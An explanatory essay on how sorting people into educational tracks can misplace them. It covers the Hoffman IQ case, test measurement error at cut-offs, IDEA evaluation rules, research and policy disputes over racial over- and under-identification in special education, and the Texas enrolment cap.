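# AI Sorting of People into Tracks and the Lasting Effects of Early Misplacement

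## What is misplacement, and how can one early decision last for years?

Tracking means assigning people to different courses, classes, programmes or levels of service based on what an institution thinks they need or can manage. Any of these is a track if it changes what the person in it learns or receives. Schools track children when they form special classes, colleges track new students when they send some to remedial mathematics, and public agencies track clients when they decide who gets intensive help. The decision is often based on a score, and AI systems now produce some of these scores.

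Misplacement means assigning someone to a track that serves them worse than another available track would. No test is exact, so any institution that sorts people will misplace some of them. The harm depends on whether anyone notices the mistake and whether the person later catches up. *Hoffman v. Board of Education*, a New York lawsuit of the 1970s, illustrates both factors because the trial brought out one man's records from age four to twenty-six.

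### One point below the cut-off

Daniel Hoffman entered kindergarten in Queens in September 1956 with a severe speech defect. The following January, Monroe Gottsegen, a psychologist who had joined the city's school system about a week earlier, gave him the Stanford-Binet, an intelligence test that depends mainly on spoken answers. Hoffman scored 74. A child who scored below 75 could go into a class for "Children with Retarded Mental Development" (CRMD), the official name for children with what schools now call intellectual disability. Gottsegen recommended that Hoffman go into one of these classes.

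One more month of mental age would have raised Hoffman's IQ score from 74 to 75. The test calculated IQ as mental age divided by actual age, times 100. Justice Shapiro, who wrote the majority opinion when the case reached New York's Appellate Division in 1978, put his mental age at four years and three months, or 51 months. Hoffman was about 69 months old, which gives a score of 74. Gottsegen also had doubts. At the trial he compared listening to the boy with listening to a faint radio through static, and the last line of his 1957 report asked that Hoffman's intelligence "be re-evaluated within a two-year period".

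Nobody gave him another intelligence test for twelve years. He spent eleven of them in CRMD classes at five different schools, then moved to a manual training centre for retarded youths. In May 1969, a month after his eighteenth birthday, a school psychologist tested him again and he scored 94, well inside the normal range. His non-verbal score was 107 and his verbal score 85.

Better information had existed from the start. Ten months before Gottsegen's test, a psychologist at a speech hospital had given the boy a non-verbal test, on which he scored 90 with a mental age of 53 months. Together, the two results imply that his mental age fell by two months in the ten months between tests. Different tests are not interchangeable, but when a child who can barely speak does so much worse on a spoken test, his difficulty with speech is the likely reason. The school never saw the earlier result.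 Gottsegen did not interview the mother, who had taken her son to the hospital and could have told him about it.

Hoffman's schoolwork then seemed to confirm the label. Teachers tested CRMD pupils in reading and mathematics twice a year, and Martuscello listed Hoffman's results in his dissent from the 1978 ruling in *Hoffman v. Board of Education*. At ten and a half, Hoffman read at a grade level of 1.6. At sixteen he read at 2.8 and did mathematics at 4.0, when an average pupil would have been at the tenth or eleventh grade. Martuscello thought it reasonable for teachers to infer that Hoffman's IQ was no higher than the first test had shown. But that inference is weakened by the fact that the scores came from a boy who could hardly speak and who was taught on the assumption that he was retarded. Expert witnesses on both sides agreed that achievement tests are not conclusive evidence of a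 child's intelligence. Hoffman's file also contained contrary evidence, since at eight and nine he had rated at the 90th percentile for readiness to learn to read.

His mother could have had him retested, since the board's policy was to retest a child whenever a parent or teacher asked. No one told her this, or that her son had missed the cut-off by one point. She learned what kind of class it was on the day she took him there. When she asked the teacher whether her son was retarded, the teacher answered, "He must be, otherwise he wouldn't be in this class."

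Hoffman was finally retested because of a decision made outside the school system. When he turned eighteen, the Social Security Administration refused to continue his payments because it found that his condition did not keep him from working. His mother came to the school upset, and the school tested him. The agency had applied its own criterion for its own reasons, so its decision did not simply repeat the school's.

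Hoffman's long wait was ordinary in the city's system. According to testimony that Martuscello accepted, the city had 13,000 to 14,000 CRMD pupils in those years and retested about 500 a year, under 4% of them. About 125 of the 500 went back to regular classes. Teachers chose children for retesting who already seemed not to fit, so that one-in-four rate can't be applied to all CRMD pupils. But the board had no way of knowing the rate among the pupils it didn't retest, who included Hoffman.

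Correcting the label did not undo the harm. The training centre served only retarded youths, so in September 1969 it turned Hoffman away, without having told him or his mother of the test result in May. At twenty-six he was working part-time as a messenger for $50 a week. A psychiatrist who testified for him said that therapy and special education could help but could not repair ten years or more of lost schooling. It is harder to say how much of this the placement caused. Hoffman's speech problem would have held him back in any class, and one doctor who saw him at twenty-one attributed his depression to it. He needed speech therapy throughout, so he probably belonged in a different track from the one he was in.

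The jury awarded him $750,000, and the Appellate Division upheld the verdict on condition that he accept $500,000. Shapiro thought the board was negligent to ignore its own psychologist's instruction. Much of the argument was over the word "re-evaluate." The board maintained that it meant looking again at a pupil's record, which teachers did constantly, whereas "retest" meant giving a new IQ test. Shapiro found this absurd, since it would turn the psychologist's special request into an order to do less than the school already did for everyone. Martuscello accepted the board's reading of "re-evaluate" as a term of art.

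In *Hoffman v. Board of Education* (1979), New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, threw out the award by four votes to three. Jasen held for the majority that, as a matter of public policy, courts should not substitute a jury's judgment for that of educators, and that families who dispute a placement should use the administrative appeals provided by law. Meyer replied in dissent that the board had failed to carry out a step in its own placement procedure, and that no one was asking the court to judge educational theory.

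Two later New York cases show how narrow the legal remedy was. *School-Malpractice Theory Rejected By N.Y. Court* (Tugend, 1985) describes Frank Torres, a Spanish-speaking boy in city care whom an agency classed as borderline retarded because of his scores on tests in English. When he was fourteen, a specialist found that he had a complex reading disability instead. The court rejected his claim, again by four to three. Donald Snow, who was deaf, scored 24 on an IQ test meant for hearing children that staff at a state institution gave him. He won $1.5 million because the court regarded the institution's error as medical malpractice. In all three cases, the child's difficulty in speaking, hearing or understanding English interfered with the test. Whether the child could recover damages depended largely on what kind of institution had made the mistake.

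### The terms

Hoffman's story supplies an example for most of the vocabulary that research on placement uses.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False placement | A person is in a support or remedial track without needing it | Hoffman in the CRMD classes |
| Missed placement | A person who needs a support track is left out of it | Hoffman's need for speech therapy at school |
| Over-identification and under-identification | Schools label a group as having a disability more often, or less often, than its members' needs warrant | A district labels 12% of a group in which 8% need help |
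| Risk ratio | The share of one group with a label, divided by the share of everyone else with it | 12% against 8% gives 1.5 |
| Cut-off | The score at which the assigned track changes | 75 |
| Marginal student | A student so close to the cut-off that a small change would alter the placement | A child who scores 74 |
| Path dependence | Where a person ends up depends on an early assignment, over and above the person's own characteristics | Two equally able children score 74 and 75 and leave school with different qualifications |
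| Lock-in | Path dependence so strong that later decisions rarely reverse the first one | Pupils can leave a class only after a retest, and few get one |
| Selective labels | Outcomes exist only for people who had the chance to produce them | Nobody saw how Hoffman would have read in a regular class |
| Feedback loop | A system's decisions change the data on which people later judge or retrain it | Low reading scores from a class that teaches little reading |
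| Audit | A planned check of a sorting system against evidence that the system did not itself produce | A non-verbal test, by an outside psychologist, of every child near the cut-off |

Fading, persistence and compounding need more careful definitions because they describe a harm that no one can observe directly. The harm a given number of years after a misplacement is the difference between what a person would have achieved by then in the better track and what they did achieve, measured by an outcome such as a reading score or yearly earnings. It fades if it shrinks over time, persists if it stays about the same, and compounds if it grows. A child who loses half a year of reading in first grade might have caught up by fifth grade, still be half a year behind, or be two years behind because every later subject depended on reading.

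The harm of a placement is measured against how the same person would have done in another track. Hoffman was three or four grades behind the average reader at ten and more than seven behind at sixteen. This widening gap doesn't show that the harm from his placement grew, because the average reader could speak clearly. To know whether it did, one would need to know how a boy with his speech defect would have read after the same years in a regular class.

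Whether harm lasts can also depend on the outcome measured. A gap in test scores may close while the student still lacks a course that a later programme requires. Harm can last without lock-in, as when a school corrects an assignment within a year but the damage continues. A pupil may also stay for years in a track that makes little difference. Hoffman suffered both a twelve-year assignment and consequences that continued after it ended.

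### What a score near the cut-off can tell

Classical test theory, the standard account of measurement error, offers a way to work out how likely it was that a child who scored 74 really belonged below 75. Harvill (1991), in *Standard Error of Measurement*, explains that an obtained score is the sum of a true score and a random error, which may come from lucky guesses or a bad morning. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in obtained scores that reflects variation in true scores. Suppose a test has a mean of 100, a standard deviation of 15 and a reliability of 0.9.

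The best estimate of the child's true score is then somewhat above 74. People with very low scores have, on average, had some bad luck, so the estimate moves back towards the mean in proportion to the unreliability of the test. The formula, as Hurlstone, in *Psychological Measurement*, sets it out for students, is the mean plus the reliability times the distance from the mean:

100 + 0.9 × (74 − 100) = 76.6

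The estimate has its own margin of error. Dudek complained that textbooks and test guides often use the wrong one, centring a band on the obtained score. The right standard error here is the standard deviation times the square root of reliability times one minus reliability:

15 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 4.5

The cut-off of 75 is 1.6 points below the estimate, or about a third of a standard error. If the errors follow a normal curve, a child who scores one point short of the cut-off has about a 64% chance of having a true score of 75 or more. On the same assumptions, the child has about a 60% chance of scoring 75 or higher on a second, equivalent test.

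These figures are illustrative. The reliability of 0.9 is assumed, and Harvill adds that the size of the error usually varies along the scale, so an overall figure may be wrong at the cut-off. The choice of mean matters more, because Hoffman's teacher had referred him for the test, and referred children score lower on average than children in general. If their average were 80 and the other figures stayed the same, his estimated true score would be 74.6, and the chance of its being 75 or more would drop to about 46%. With either mean, a score of 74 is very weak evidence of which side of 75 the child belongs on.

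The calculation also covers only random error, and the problem in Hoffman's case was probably bias. Harvill notes that a "true" score, by definition, includes any bias that affects the person every time, such as poor reading on a test meant to measure something else. A spoken test that understates the ability of a boy with a speech defect will do so again next year, and the second result will seem to confirm the first. Repeating the Stanford-Binet in 1959 might have helped him by chance, but a non-verbal test would have addressed the cause.

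Suppose that in a population of 1,000 people, 100 need a support track, and a screening test is right 90% of the time for both those who need support and those who do not.

| | Flagged for support | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need support | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Do not need support | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

The screen flags 180 people, half of whom do not need the track, and misses 10 who do. Half the flags are wrong even though the screen is working as intended, because people who do not need support outnumber those who do by nine to one. A 10% error rate in the larger group therefore produces as many flags as a 90% success rate in the smaller one. If only 20 in 1,000 people needed support, the same screen would flag 116 people and be wrong about 98 of them.

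A second test can reduce the number of people placed wrongly. If the 180 take another test with the same accuracy, whose mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, and only those who fail both are placed, the track holds 90 people, of whom 9 do not need it. But the number of people who need support and do not get it rises from 10 to 19. If the second test tends to make the same mistakes as the first, most of the 90 people wrongly placed will fail it too, and everyone involved will be more confident in those placements. This trade-off between the two kinds of error applies to individuals from any group. Whether American schools over-identify or under-identify particular groups of children is a separate and long-running dispute.

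### How placement works under IDEA

Congress passed the law now called the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) in 1975, six years after Hoffman left school. It entitles eligible children to a free public education suited to their needs. When the law took effect in 1976, schools identified about 3.6 million students for special education, or 8% of public enrolment, according to Education Week (2025). By 2024 the number was nearly 8.2 million, according to Disability Scoop's *Special Ed Enrollment Tops 8 Million Nationwide* (2026), and a third of the school-age students in that group had a specific learning disability. More than 68% of students in special education now spend at least four-fifths of the day in mainstream classrooms, so the track is now more often a set of services than a separate classroom.

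*Evaluations and Reevaluations*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, describes the procedure. A parent or a public agency can ask for an evaluation, and once the parent consents, the school has 60 days to complete it unless the state sets another limit. A group of professionals and the parent then decide whether the child has a disability that calls for special education. If so, they write an individualized education program (IEP), a plan of goals and services. The school must reevaluate the child at least once every three years unless it and the parent agree that this is unnecessary, and sooner if a parent or teacher asks.

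Several of the rules seem to address problems in Hoffman's case. A school may not use a single measure as the sole basis for a placement. When a child has impaired speech, evaluators must choose tests that measure the child's aptitude rather than the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure speech. They must also gather information from the parents, which might have revealed the hospital's score of 90. A school may not find that a child has a disability when the deciding factor is poor teaching in reading or mathematics, or limited English, which was Torres's difficulty.

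These safeguards take time and staff. In *The Special Education Assessment Conundrum*, a study of California, Kozleski (2026) estimates that a full evaluation takes 10 to 25 or more professional hours and costs about $2,500 to $4,000. The recommended ratio is one school psychologist for every 500–750 students, but California has about one for every 1,000. Kozleski finds that decisions about children with milder difficulties are often inconsistent, with children who have similar profiles qualifying in one district or school but not in another. Hurried evaluations place some children wrongly and miss others who need services. Federal supervision is also changing. The federal special education office helps states carry out the law and manages about $15 billion. NPR's *Special education head at Education Department abruptly resigns* (2026) reported in September that nearly all of the office's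 staff were about to move to the Department of Health and Human Services.

The three-year reevaluation is the rule that would have mattered most to Hoffman, but it does not always require a new test. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the team begin with the data it already has, including earlier evaluations, classroom tests, teachers' observations and information from the parents. If the team decides that this is enough, it need not test the child again. It must tell the parents why, and tell them that they can ask for a new test, which Hoffman's mother was never told. If they do not ask, a school can meet its duty to reevaluate by reviewing the file, which is what New York's board argued it had done for Hoffman every year.

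## Were too many children placed in special education, or too few?

While Daniel Hoffman was still waiting for his second intelligence test, critics began to argue that American schools were misplacing whole groups of children. Lloyd Dunn, a professor who had promoted special classes for most of the previous twenty years, made this argument in 1968 in *Special Education for the Mildly Retarded*. He estimated that 60% to 80% of the pupils in such classes came from poor or minority families and argued that most would do at least as well in regular classes with extra help.

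### The charge of over-identification

In *Labeling the Mentally Retarded* (1973), the sociologist Jane Mercer reported that the public schools in Riverside, California, had labelled more people as retarded than any other organisation in the city. Mexican American and Black children were heavily overrepresented among those labelled. Mercer also tested a sample of residents and asked about their everyday competence. Many Black and Mexican American residents with very low IQ scores coped well with daily life, while white residents with equally low scores generally did not.

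Two California lawsuits challenged the placement of minority children in special education. In *Diana v. State Board of Education*, nine Mexican American children sued over their placement in classes for the "mentally retarded", which was based on tests in English. When a bilingual examiner retested them, most scored above the cut-off. The state settled in 1970 and agreed to test children in their home language. *Larry P. v. Riles* concerned Black children, who made up about 10% of California's pupils but about 25% of those in classes for the "educable mentally retarded". Judge Robert Peckham ruled in 1979 that the IQ tests used for these placements were racially biased, and he barred the state from using them to put Black children in such classes. A year later, a federal judge in Chicago examined much the same tests and found almost no bias in them.

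In *Placing Children in Special Education* (1982), a National Research Council panel argued that unequal numbers signal harm only if children enter special education because of poor teaching or an invalid assessment, or if the special class teaches them less than they would have learned elsewhere. Federal policy came to rely on the numbers, which are much easier to collect than evidence on either point.

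### How the risk ratio works

The California figures show how to calculate a risk ratio. Suppose the state had 100,000 pupils and 1,000 of them were in these classes. Of the 10,000 Black pupils, 250 would be in the classes, or 2.5%. Of the 90,000 others, 750 would be, or 0.83%. Dividing 2.5 by 0.83 gives a risk ratio of 3.0.

In 2004 Congress, citing the over-identification of Black children, amended IDEA to make states check each school district's numbers for "significant disproportionality" by race in identification, placement and discipline. A flagged district must spend 15% of its main federal special education grant on early help for struggling pupils. The law did not define the term, so each state wrote its own definition. *Federal Oversight of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education* (Turner and Jackson, 2026), an evidence review that favours federal oversight, reports that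 many states flagged few or no districts despite clear racial gaps. In 2016 the Education Department required every state to use risk ratios and a common method, but states still choose the threshold that counts as too high.

The America First Policy Institute wants to end the rule. Its brief *Getting DEI out of IDEA* (Eden, 2026) reports that each district needs 98 calculations, one for each of seven racial groups in each of 14 categories of identification, placement and discipline. States flagged about 3% of districts in 2016 and 5% in 2021. The share rose from 1% to 13% in Wisconsin and from zero to 18% in Tennessee.

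Eden also illustrates a weakness of the ratio with a district that has 100 Black and 300 white students and identifies ten in each group as having a learning disability. The rates are 10% and 3.3%, so the ratio is 3.0. If the state's threshold were 2.5, the district could get under it by identifying only eight Black students, which gives 2.4, or thirteen white students, which gives 2.3. Either change would satisfy the rule whether or not the children have a disability. In a district this small, identifying one more Black student raises the ratio from 3.0 to 3.3.

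National risk ratios are lower. In Education Next's *Race, Poverty, and Interpreting Overrepresentation in Special Education*, public policy scholar Nora Gordon reports ratios of 1.4 for Black students, 1.7 for Native Americans, 0.9 for white students, 0.5 for Asians, and about 1 for Hispanic students. She argues that these ratios show that Black students are more likely than others to be in special education, but not whether they are *too* likely to be there. Black children were three times as likely as white children to live in poor families in 2015, and more than twice as likely to have raised blood lead levels. If poverty and lead cause disabilities, a fair system would have a risk ratio above 1 for Black students.

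### The finding of under-identification

To find out whether Black children are too likely to be in special education, researchers have to compare children with the same need. According to a 2002 National Research Council report, no database then allowed this. Paul Morgan, George Farkas and colleagues tried to approximate the comparison with the Early Childhood Longitudinal Study, a federal survey that followed about 20,000 children who were in kindergarten in 1998–99. The survey recorded family circumstances, test scores and teachers' reports of behaviour.

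In their early work, which Hibel led in 2010, the researchers added the controls one at a time. The results are odds ratios, where the odds are the chance of receiving special education divided by the chance of not receiving it. When they controlled only for sex, the odds for Black children were 1.25 times those for white children. When they also controlled for family socioeconomic status, the ratio fell to 0.91, too close to 1 to count as a difference. Once they added a test score, Black children were less likely than white children to be in special education.

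In *Minorities Are Disproportionately Underrepresented in Special Education* (2015), Morgan and colleagues followed the same children to the end of middle school. They estimated the odds that a school would identify a child as having a disability at each stage, controlling for birth weight, family income, early achievement and behaviour, among other factors. Black children's odds of being identified with a learning disability were 58% lower than those of similar white children. Across all five disability categories examined, their odds were 57% to 77% lower. These categories included intellectual disability and emotional disturbance, for which Black children's unadjusted rates are about twice those of other children.

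In 2017 the team repeated the analysis with the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a large national sample of students. Among fourth-graders the unadjusted odds ratio was 1.03, so Black and white students were about equally likely to receive special education services. It fell to 0.84 after the researchers controlled for sex, eligibility for subsidised lunches and status as an English learner. If 15% of white students were in special education, the share of similar Black students would be about 13% at an odds ratio of 0.84. Controlling for reading scores widened the gap, which appeared from elementary school to high school and at every level of achievement.

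Skiba and colleagues replied to the earlier study in *Risks and Consequences of Oversimplifying Educational Inequities* (2016). They doubted that the survey's sample could support conclusions about special education, and they objected to overturning decades of research based on it. The 2017 study partly addressed the sampling concern by using different data. It could not address a deeper objection, which applies to any dataset in which researchers control for test scores.

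### How controlling for test scores can mislead

*A Critical Appraisal of the Evidence on Racial Disproportionality in Special Education* (Fish, Shores and Souto Maior, 2025) raised this objection and also questioned the quality of the data. *IDEA-Aligned Estimates of Racial Disproportionality in Special Education versus Conventional Approaches* (Souto-Maior, Shores and Fish, 2026) developed the objection mathematically. It starts from IDEA's rule that the effects of poor teaching or poverty do not count as a disability, so the comparison that matters is between Black and white children with the same disability-related need. No survey records that need, so researchers use test scores and family background in its place, but a low score can come from a disability or from bad schooling.

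In a hypothetical example, 1,000 white and 1,000 Black children come from families with the same income. In each group, 100 children have a disability. All 100 score low on a reading test, and their schools identify all of them and no one else. The only difference between the groups is that more of the Black children attend schools that teach reading badly, so more of them score low without having a disability.

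| | White children | Black children |
|---|---|---|
| Disability, low score, in special education | 100 | 100 |
| No disability, low score because of poor teaching | 90 | 270 |
| No disability, higher score | 810 | 630 |
| Total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of all children in special education | 10% | 10% |
| Share of low scorers in special education | 53% | 27% |

Before any adjustment, the rates are equal, as they should be. Among children with low scores, 100 out of 190 white children and 100 out of 370 Black children are in special education. The odds of placement are 67% lower for the Black children, which is within the range that Morgan and colleagues reported. Adjusting for scores created this gap, because a low score is stronger evidence of disability in the group with better teaching.

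Controlling for scores can also hide over-identification. Suppose the school also places 30 Black children who have no disability, chosen from those with low scores. Now 13% of Black children are in special education when 10% need it. Among low-scoring Black children the share is 130 out of 370, or 35%, still below the 53% for low-scoring white children. A researcher who controlled for scores would conclude that the school was placing too few Black children in special education when it was placing too many.

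The table can also be read in Morgan's favour. If all the low scorers had a disability, the school would be missing 90 of the 190 white children who needed help and 270 of the 370 Black children, with the same test scores and placements. Choosing between the two interpretations requires outside evidence about why the 270 children read badly.

Souto-Maior and colleagues point out that the standard regression model, which estimates the racial gap in placement while holding other factors constant, is right only if the Black–white achievement gap that remains after controlling for socioeconomic status reflects only disability. To calculate how much more common disability would have to be among Black children for that to be true, they divide the remaining achievement gap by the gap between children with and without disabilities, which is about 1.2 standard deviations in reading. They get a difference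 of 47 percentage points. However, the achievement gap they use, 0.56, is in years of schooling in their own table, not standard deviations. The fifth-grade reading gap in the same table is 0.33 standard deviations after adjustment, which gives about 28 points. That is still far too large to be plausible. In 2022–23, 18.9% of Black students and 15.6% of white students received special education services, a difference of 3.3 points.

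To see how large the bias might be, Souto-Maior and colleagues simulated students whose race had no effect on identification. Each run had 20,000 students, a quarter of them Black, and 15% of students of each race had a disability. Black students had lower socioeconomic status on average and, at any given status, fewer opportunities to learn. The simulation ran 500 times for each combination of settings. The standard model estimated that Black students' identification rate was about 3 percentage points below white students' when the true gap was zero. The bias came close to zero only when socioeconomic status captured almost all of the difference in opportunity, or when test scores gave little information about disability.

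Souto-Maior and colleagues go too far in concluding that this bias is big enough to explain the under-identification reported in earlier studies. The bias is three points out of 15, or a fifth of the rate, whereas Morgan and colleagues found odds that were lower by more than half. A larger bias is possible, as the table above shows, but it requires stronger assumptions than those in the simulation. The published estimates that Souto-Maior and colleagues list for comparison also come from models that did not control for achievement, so a bias from achievement controls can't explain them.

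Morgan's main defence against unmeasured causes is the E-value, which measures how strongly a missing factor would have to be linked to both race and special education to eliminate the result. Morgan argued in 2021 that these links would have to be implausibly strong. Souto-Maior and colleagues reply that the E-value tests only for omitted factors and assumes the existing controls are sound, whereas they object to one of those controls. In their simulations, the E-value tended to be highest where the standard estimate was furthest from the truth. They are right that the E-value does not answer their objection, and the same reasoning limits what replication can add. Repeating the model on the national test data, or on more recent years of it, as Morgan and colleagues did in 2025, repeats any bias the model contains.

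The estimates without achievement controls are harder for the critics to dismiss. Adjusting for family background alone removed the excess among Black children in the kindergarten survey and turned it into a shortfall in the national test data. Souto-Maior and colleagues claim only that the evidence does not establish under-identification. They regard parity as consistent with the data and say over-identification remains possible, though it would require some factor, such as lead exposure, that lowers Black children's achievement and also raises their chance of entering special education.

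### Birth records from Florida

In *School Segregation and Racial Gaps in Special Education Identification* (2021), Todd Elder, David Figlio, Scott Imberman and Claudia Persico linked Florida children's birth records to their later school records. Instead of test scores, they used facts recorded at birth, such as the baby's weight and the mother's education, which come before any teaching and so cannot reflect its quality. From these they predicted how often schools would identify Black children as needing special education if they treated them like white children with similar circumstances at birth.

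Black children entered special education less often than predicted. In kindergarten, they were 2.5 percentage points less likely than white children to be in special education before adjustment and 3.4 points less likely after it. By fourth grade, they were half a point more likely before adjustment and 2.3 points less likely after it. Eden puts the adjusted fourth-grade gap at 13% of the expected rate. This gap is much smaller than those Morgan and colleagues found, and the evidence for it is better because poor teaching cannot distort the controls.

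The prediction comes from how schools place white children, and schools may be making mistakes with them too. If schools often mistake the effects of poverty for disability among poor white children, the prediction is too high, and Black children's lower placement rate may be correct. But if Black children are exposed to more hazards after birth, such as lead, than white children with similar birth records, their need would be greater than predicted, and the true shortfall would be larger than 2.3 points.

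Black children were in special education more often than their birth records predicted in schools with few minority students, and much less often in schools with many. Hispanic students followed a similar pattern, and white students followed the reverse. Elder and colleagues found that differences in school resources, family income and achievement were unlikely to explain these patterns. They suggest that staff notice a disability more readily in a child who stands out from the majority of the school.

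This could explain why studies of different places disagree. Gordon cites Sullivan and Bal's study of one Midwestern city, where Black students were more likely than others to be in special education even after controls for income. The answer also depends on the disability. Turner and Jackson describe a study by Grindal and colleagues of 4.5 million students in three states. Among students who were not poor, Black students were at least twice as likely as white students to be labelled with emotional disturbance or intellectual disability. These labels depend on the judgement of school staff, and the gaps were smaller for conditions that doctors usually diagnose. In one state, 16.2% of these Black students were likely to be in a separate classroom, compared with 10.3% of the white students. Students with similar incomes may still differ in need, but the larger gaps in categories that rely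 on judgement are what one would expect if bias played a part. Waitoller (2026), in *NEPC Review*, also concludes from the wider literature that over-identification and under-identification both occur, and that the pattern varies by category, group and place.

### The fight over federal monitoring

The research dispute has become part of a political one. Souto-Maior and colleagues note that the Heritage Foundation's Project 2025, a plan for a conservative administration, cited Morgan's work to argue against the 2016 rule. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop, where they could, treating unequal effects as evidence of discrimination. In August a Federal Register notice proposed removing the section on significant disproportionality from states' annual application for IDEA funds.

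News reports wrongly presented the Department's proposed change to the state application for IDEA funds as an end to data collection. The Advocacy Institute's *Proposed change to Annual State Application for IDEA Funds creates confusion* explains that states would still have to collect the data, and that they seldom had to complete the affected section of the application. States used that section to report how they calculated their ratios and when they changed the method. The Department repeated the proposal in January 2026. The attorneys general of 17 states objected in a letter that the California Attorney General published, and twenty organisations objected in EdTrust's *Joint Comment Opposing the Department's Proposal* (2026).

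In March 2026 the Department went further and proposed cutting back IDEA's separate set of annual indicators, which track whether unequal rates are "the result of inappropriate identification". *The promises and pitfalls of mandating racial equity in special education* traces the two systems to the 2004 law, in which legislators accidentally wrote two definitions of racial inequity, one based on a numerical threshold and the other on causes. The proposal would drop the indicator for identification within particular disability categories and both indicators on suspension and expulsion, and would shorten the indicator for special education as a whole. Eighteen states and the District of Columbia opposed it in the California Attorney General's *Comments on Revisions to Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). They pointed out that states must collect most of the underlying data anyway,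 and that the Department expected to save only seventeen hours of reporting.

The Department was removing other protections at the same time. In July it rescinded its long-standing rule on disparate impact. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reported that it would no longer treat a school policy that falls harder on one group as discrimination unless the discrimination was intentional. In August the Department told schools not to consider race in decisions about discipline. DREDF, a disability rights group, condemned both moves in *Department of Education Discipline Guidance Will Harm Disabled Students of Color* (2026), but noted that punishing a child for behaviour caused by a disability remained illegal. In December the Department withdrew 118 guidance documents. Modan's *Education Department rescinds 118 guidance documents* (2026) reported that many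 of them concerned the inclusion of students in special education and students of colour. None of these measures repeals the 2004 statute or the 2016 rule, so states must still calculate the ratios and flagged districts must still redirect the money.

Eden wants both the statutory requirement and the rule eliminated. Eden argues that the rule addresses a problem that does not exist and makes the real one worse, because a district near the rule's threshold has a reason to refuse services to Black children who need them. Eden also objects to how the money is spent. The Shawnee Mission district in Kansas had to redirect $916,826 of about $6 million in federal special education funds, and it spent nearly half a million dollars over two years on a diversity coordinator and teacher training. No public record shows how common such spending is. Eden adds that special education helps children, citing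 studies in Texas, New York City and Indiana in which test scores rose after children entered it, and that a lower placement rate would therefore deprive Black children of a benefit.

Even if Morgan is wrong, the worry about incentives remains, because refusing a child improves a district's ratio as much as correcting a mistake does. Texas once limited total enrolment in special education, and its districts turned away children to meet the limit. Eden, though, offers no cases in which the disproportionality rule had that effect. Gordon shares the worry but would keep the reporting, because the figures can reveal a district whose practices need examining. Gordon objects instead to fixed thresholds, which apply equally to a district where Black and white families have similar incomes and to one where Black families are much poorer. Federal data offer no easy way to adjust for this difference.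 States do not have to report special education figures by family income, according to the Century Foundation, a think tank.

Supporters of the oversight rely mainly on what happened without it. Before 2016, many states set thresholds so high that they flagged almost nobody. Recent federal inspections, which Turner and Jackson summarise, found that Indiana had no adequate system for applying the rule and that Idaho could not tell whether its disparities came from unlawful practices. Turner and Jackson worry that nobody will notice existing disparities if federal enforcement weakens, though they do not expect disparities to jump. Child Trends' *Policymakers cannot ignore the overrepresentation of black students in special education* makes a similar case while accepting that some communities may wrongly deny services to children of colour.

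Turner and Jackson also concede that there is no conclusive evidence that the 2016 rule reduced disparities. This weakens the case for the rule as a remedy, but it also makes it less likely that the rule caused districts to deny special education to Black children on a large scale, which would have reduced the measured disparities.

### What a group rate leaves out

Neither side's figures show which children were misplaced. Suppose a district has two schools, each with 100 Black children, 15 of whom need special education. The first school has mostly white pupils and places 20 of its Black children in special education. The second has mostly Black pupils and places 10. The district's rate for Black children is 30 out of 200, or 15%, which matches their need. If 15% of its other children are also in special education, the risk ratio is 1.0 and no state would flag the district. Yet at least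 five Black children in the first school are in special education without needing it, and at least five in the second need it but don't receive it. The true numbers could be much higher, because the first school might also have missed some of the 15 who need it.

Both errors can also happen to the same child. In a 2017 experiment by Fish, which Turner and Jackson describe, teachers were more likely to refer Black students for evaluation when the difficulty was behavioural, and white students when it was academic. A Black boy who misbehaves because he cannot read may therefore be labelled emotionally disturbed and get no help with reading. He would count in his district's ratio only as an identified child, and finding out that he was in the wrong track would require reassessing him.

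## What happened to children who were wrongly placed or wrongly refused?

Reassessing a child can show whether a label is right, but not whether the child would have done better without it. Comparing students who left special education with those who stayed doesn't show this either. *The Long-Run Impacts of Special Education* (Ballis and Heath, 2021) covers Texas children who were in special education in fifth grade in the early 2000s. Of those who had left by ninth grade, 48% went on to college, against 27% of those who stayed. But the students who left had scored far higher in fourth grade, so they would probably have done better in either track. To isolate the effect of the label, researchers need students who lose it for reasons unrelated to their progress. A Texas policy created a large group of such students in 2005.

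### The Texas caps

In the 2004–05 school year, soon after a state budget cut, the Texas Education Agency began rating every school district on the share of its students in special education. The target was 8.5% or less. The average district was at 13%, and only 9% of districts met the target. The rest had to write improvement plans or accept visits from outside monitors, depending on how far above the target they were. Over the next decade the statewide share fell to 8.5%, which by 2018 meant about 225,000 fewer students in special education each year.

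Chalkbeat's *Hit hardest by Texas' illegal special education cap* points out that the target had no scientific basis, though some school staff assumed it did. Few parents knew about it until the Houston Chronicle exposed it in 2016. Texas dropped the cap in 2017, and a year later the federal Education Department found that the cap had violated disability law.

The same rating system limited the over-representation of Black and Hispanic students. According to *The Effects of Disproportionality Among Minority Students in Special Education* (Heath and Ballis, 2019), a group's share of special education could exceed its share of the district's enrolment by no more than one percentage point. If Black students made up 20% of a district, they could make up at most 21% of its special education students. The federal government did not rule these limits illegal. Districts far above the enrolment cap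 were not especially likely to be far above the limit for Black students, so the researchers could estimate the effect of each limit separately.

### How the enrolment cap study worked

Because every district came under the cap at the same time, Ballis and Heath compared districts by how much they had to cut. A district at 13% had to cut 4.5 percentage points, while a district at 8.5% had to cut nothing. Exposure to the cap also varied by age. Children who were in fifth grade in 2004–05 spent sixth through ninth grade under the cap, whereas those in fifth grade in 2000–01 had finished ninth grade before it took effect.

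The researchers calculated each student's exposure by multiplying the district's distance above 8.5% by the fraction of the years between fifth and ninth grade that the student spent under the cap. A fully exposed student in a district at 13% scores 4.5, and a half-exposed student in a district at 10.5% scores 1. They then used a method called difference-in-differences to test whether outcomes worsened more from older to younger students in the districts under greater pressure. The method assumes that, without the cap, those districts would have followed the same trend as the rest. Outcomes for students too old to be affected did not diverge between the districts, which supports that assumption.

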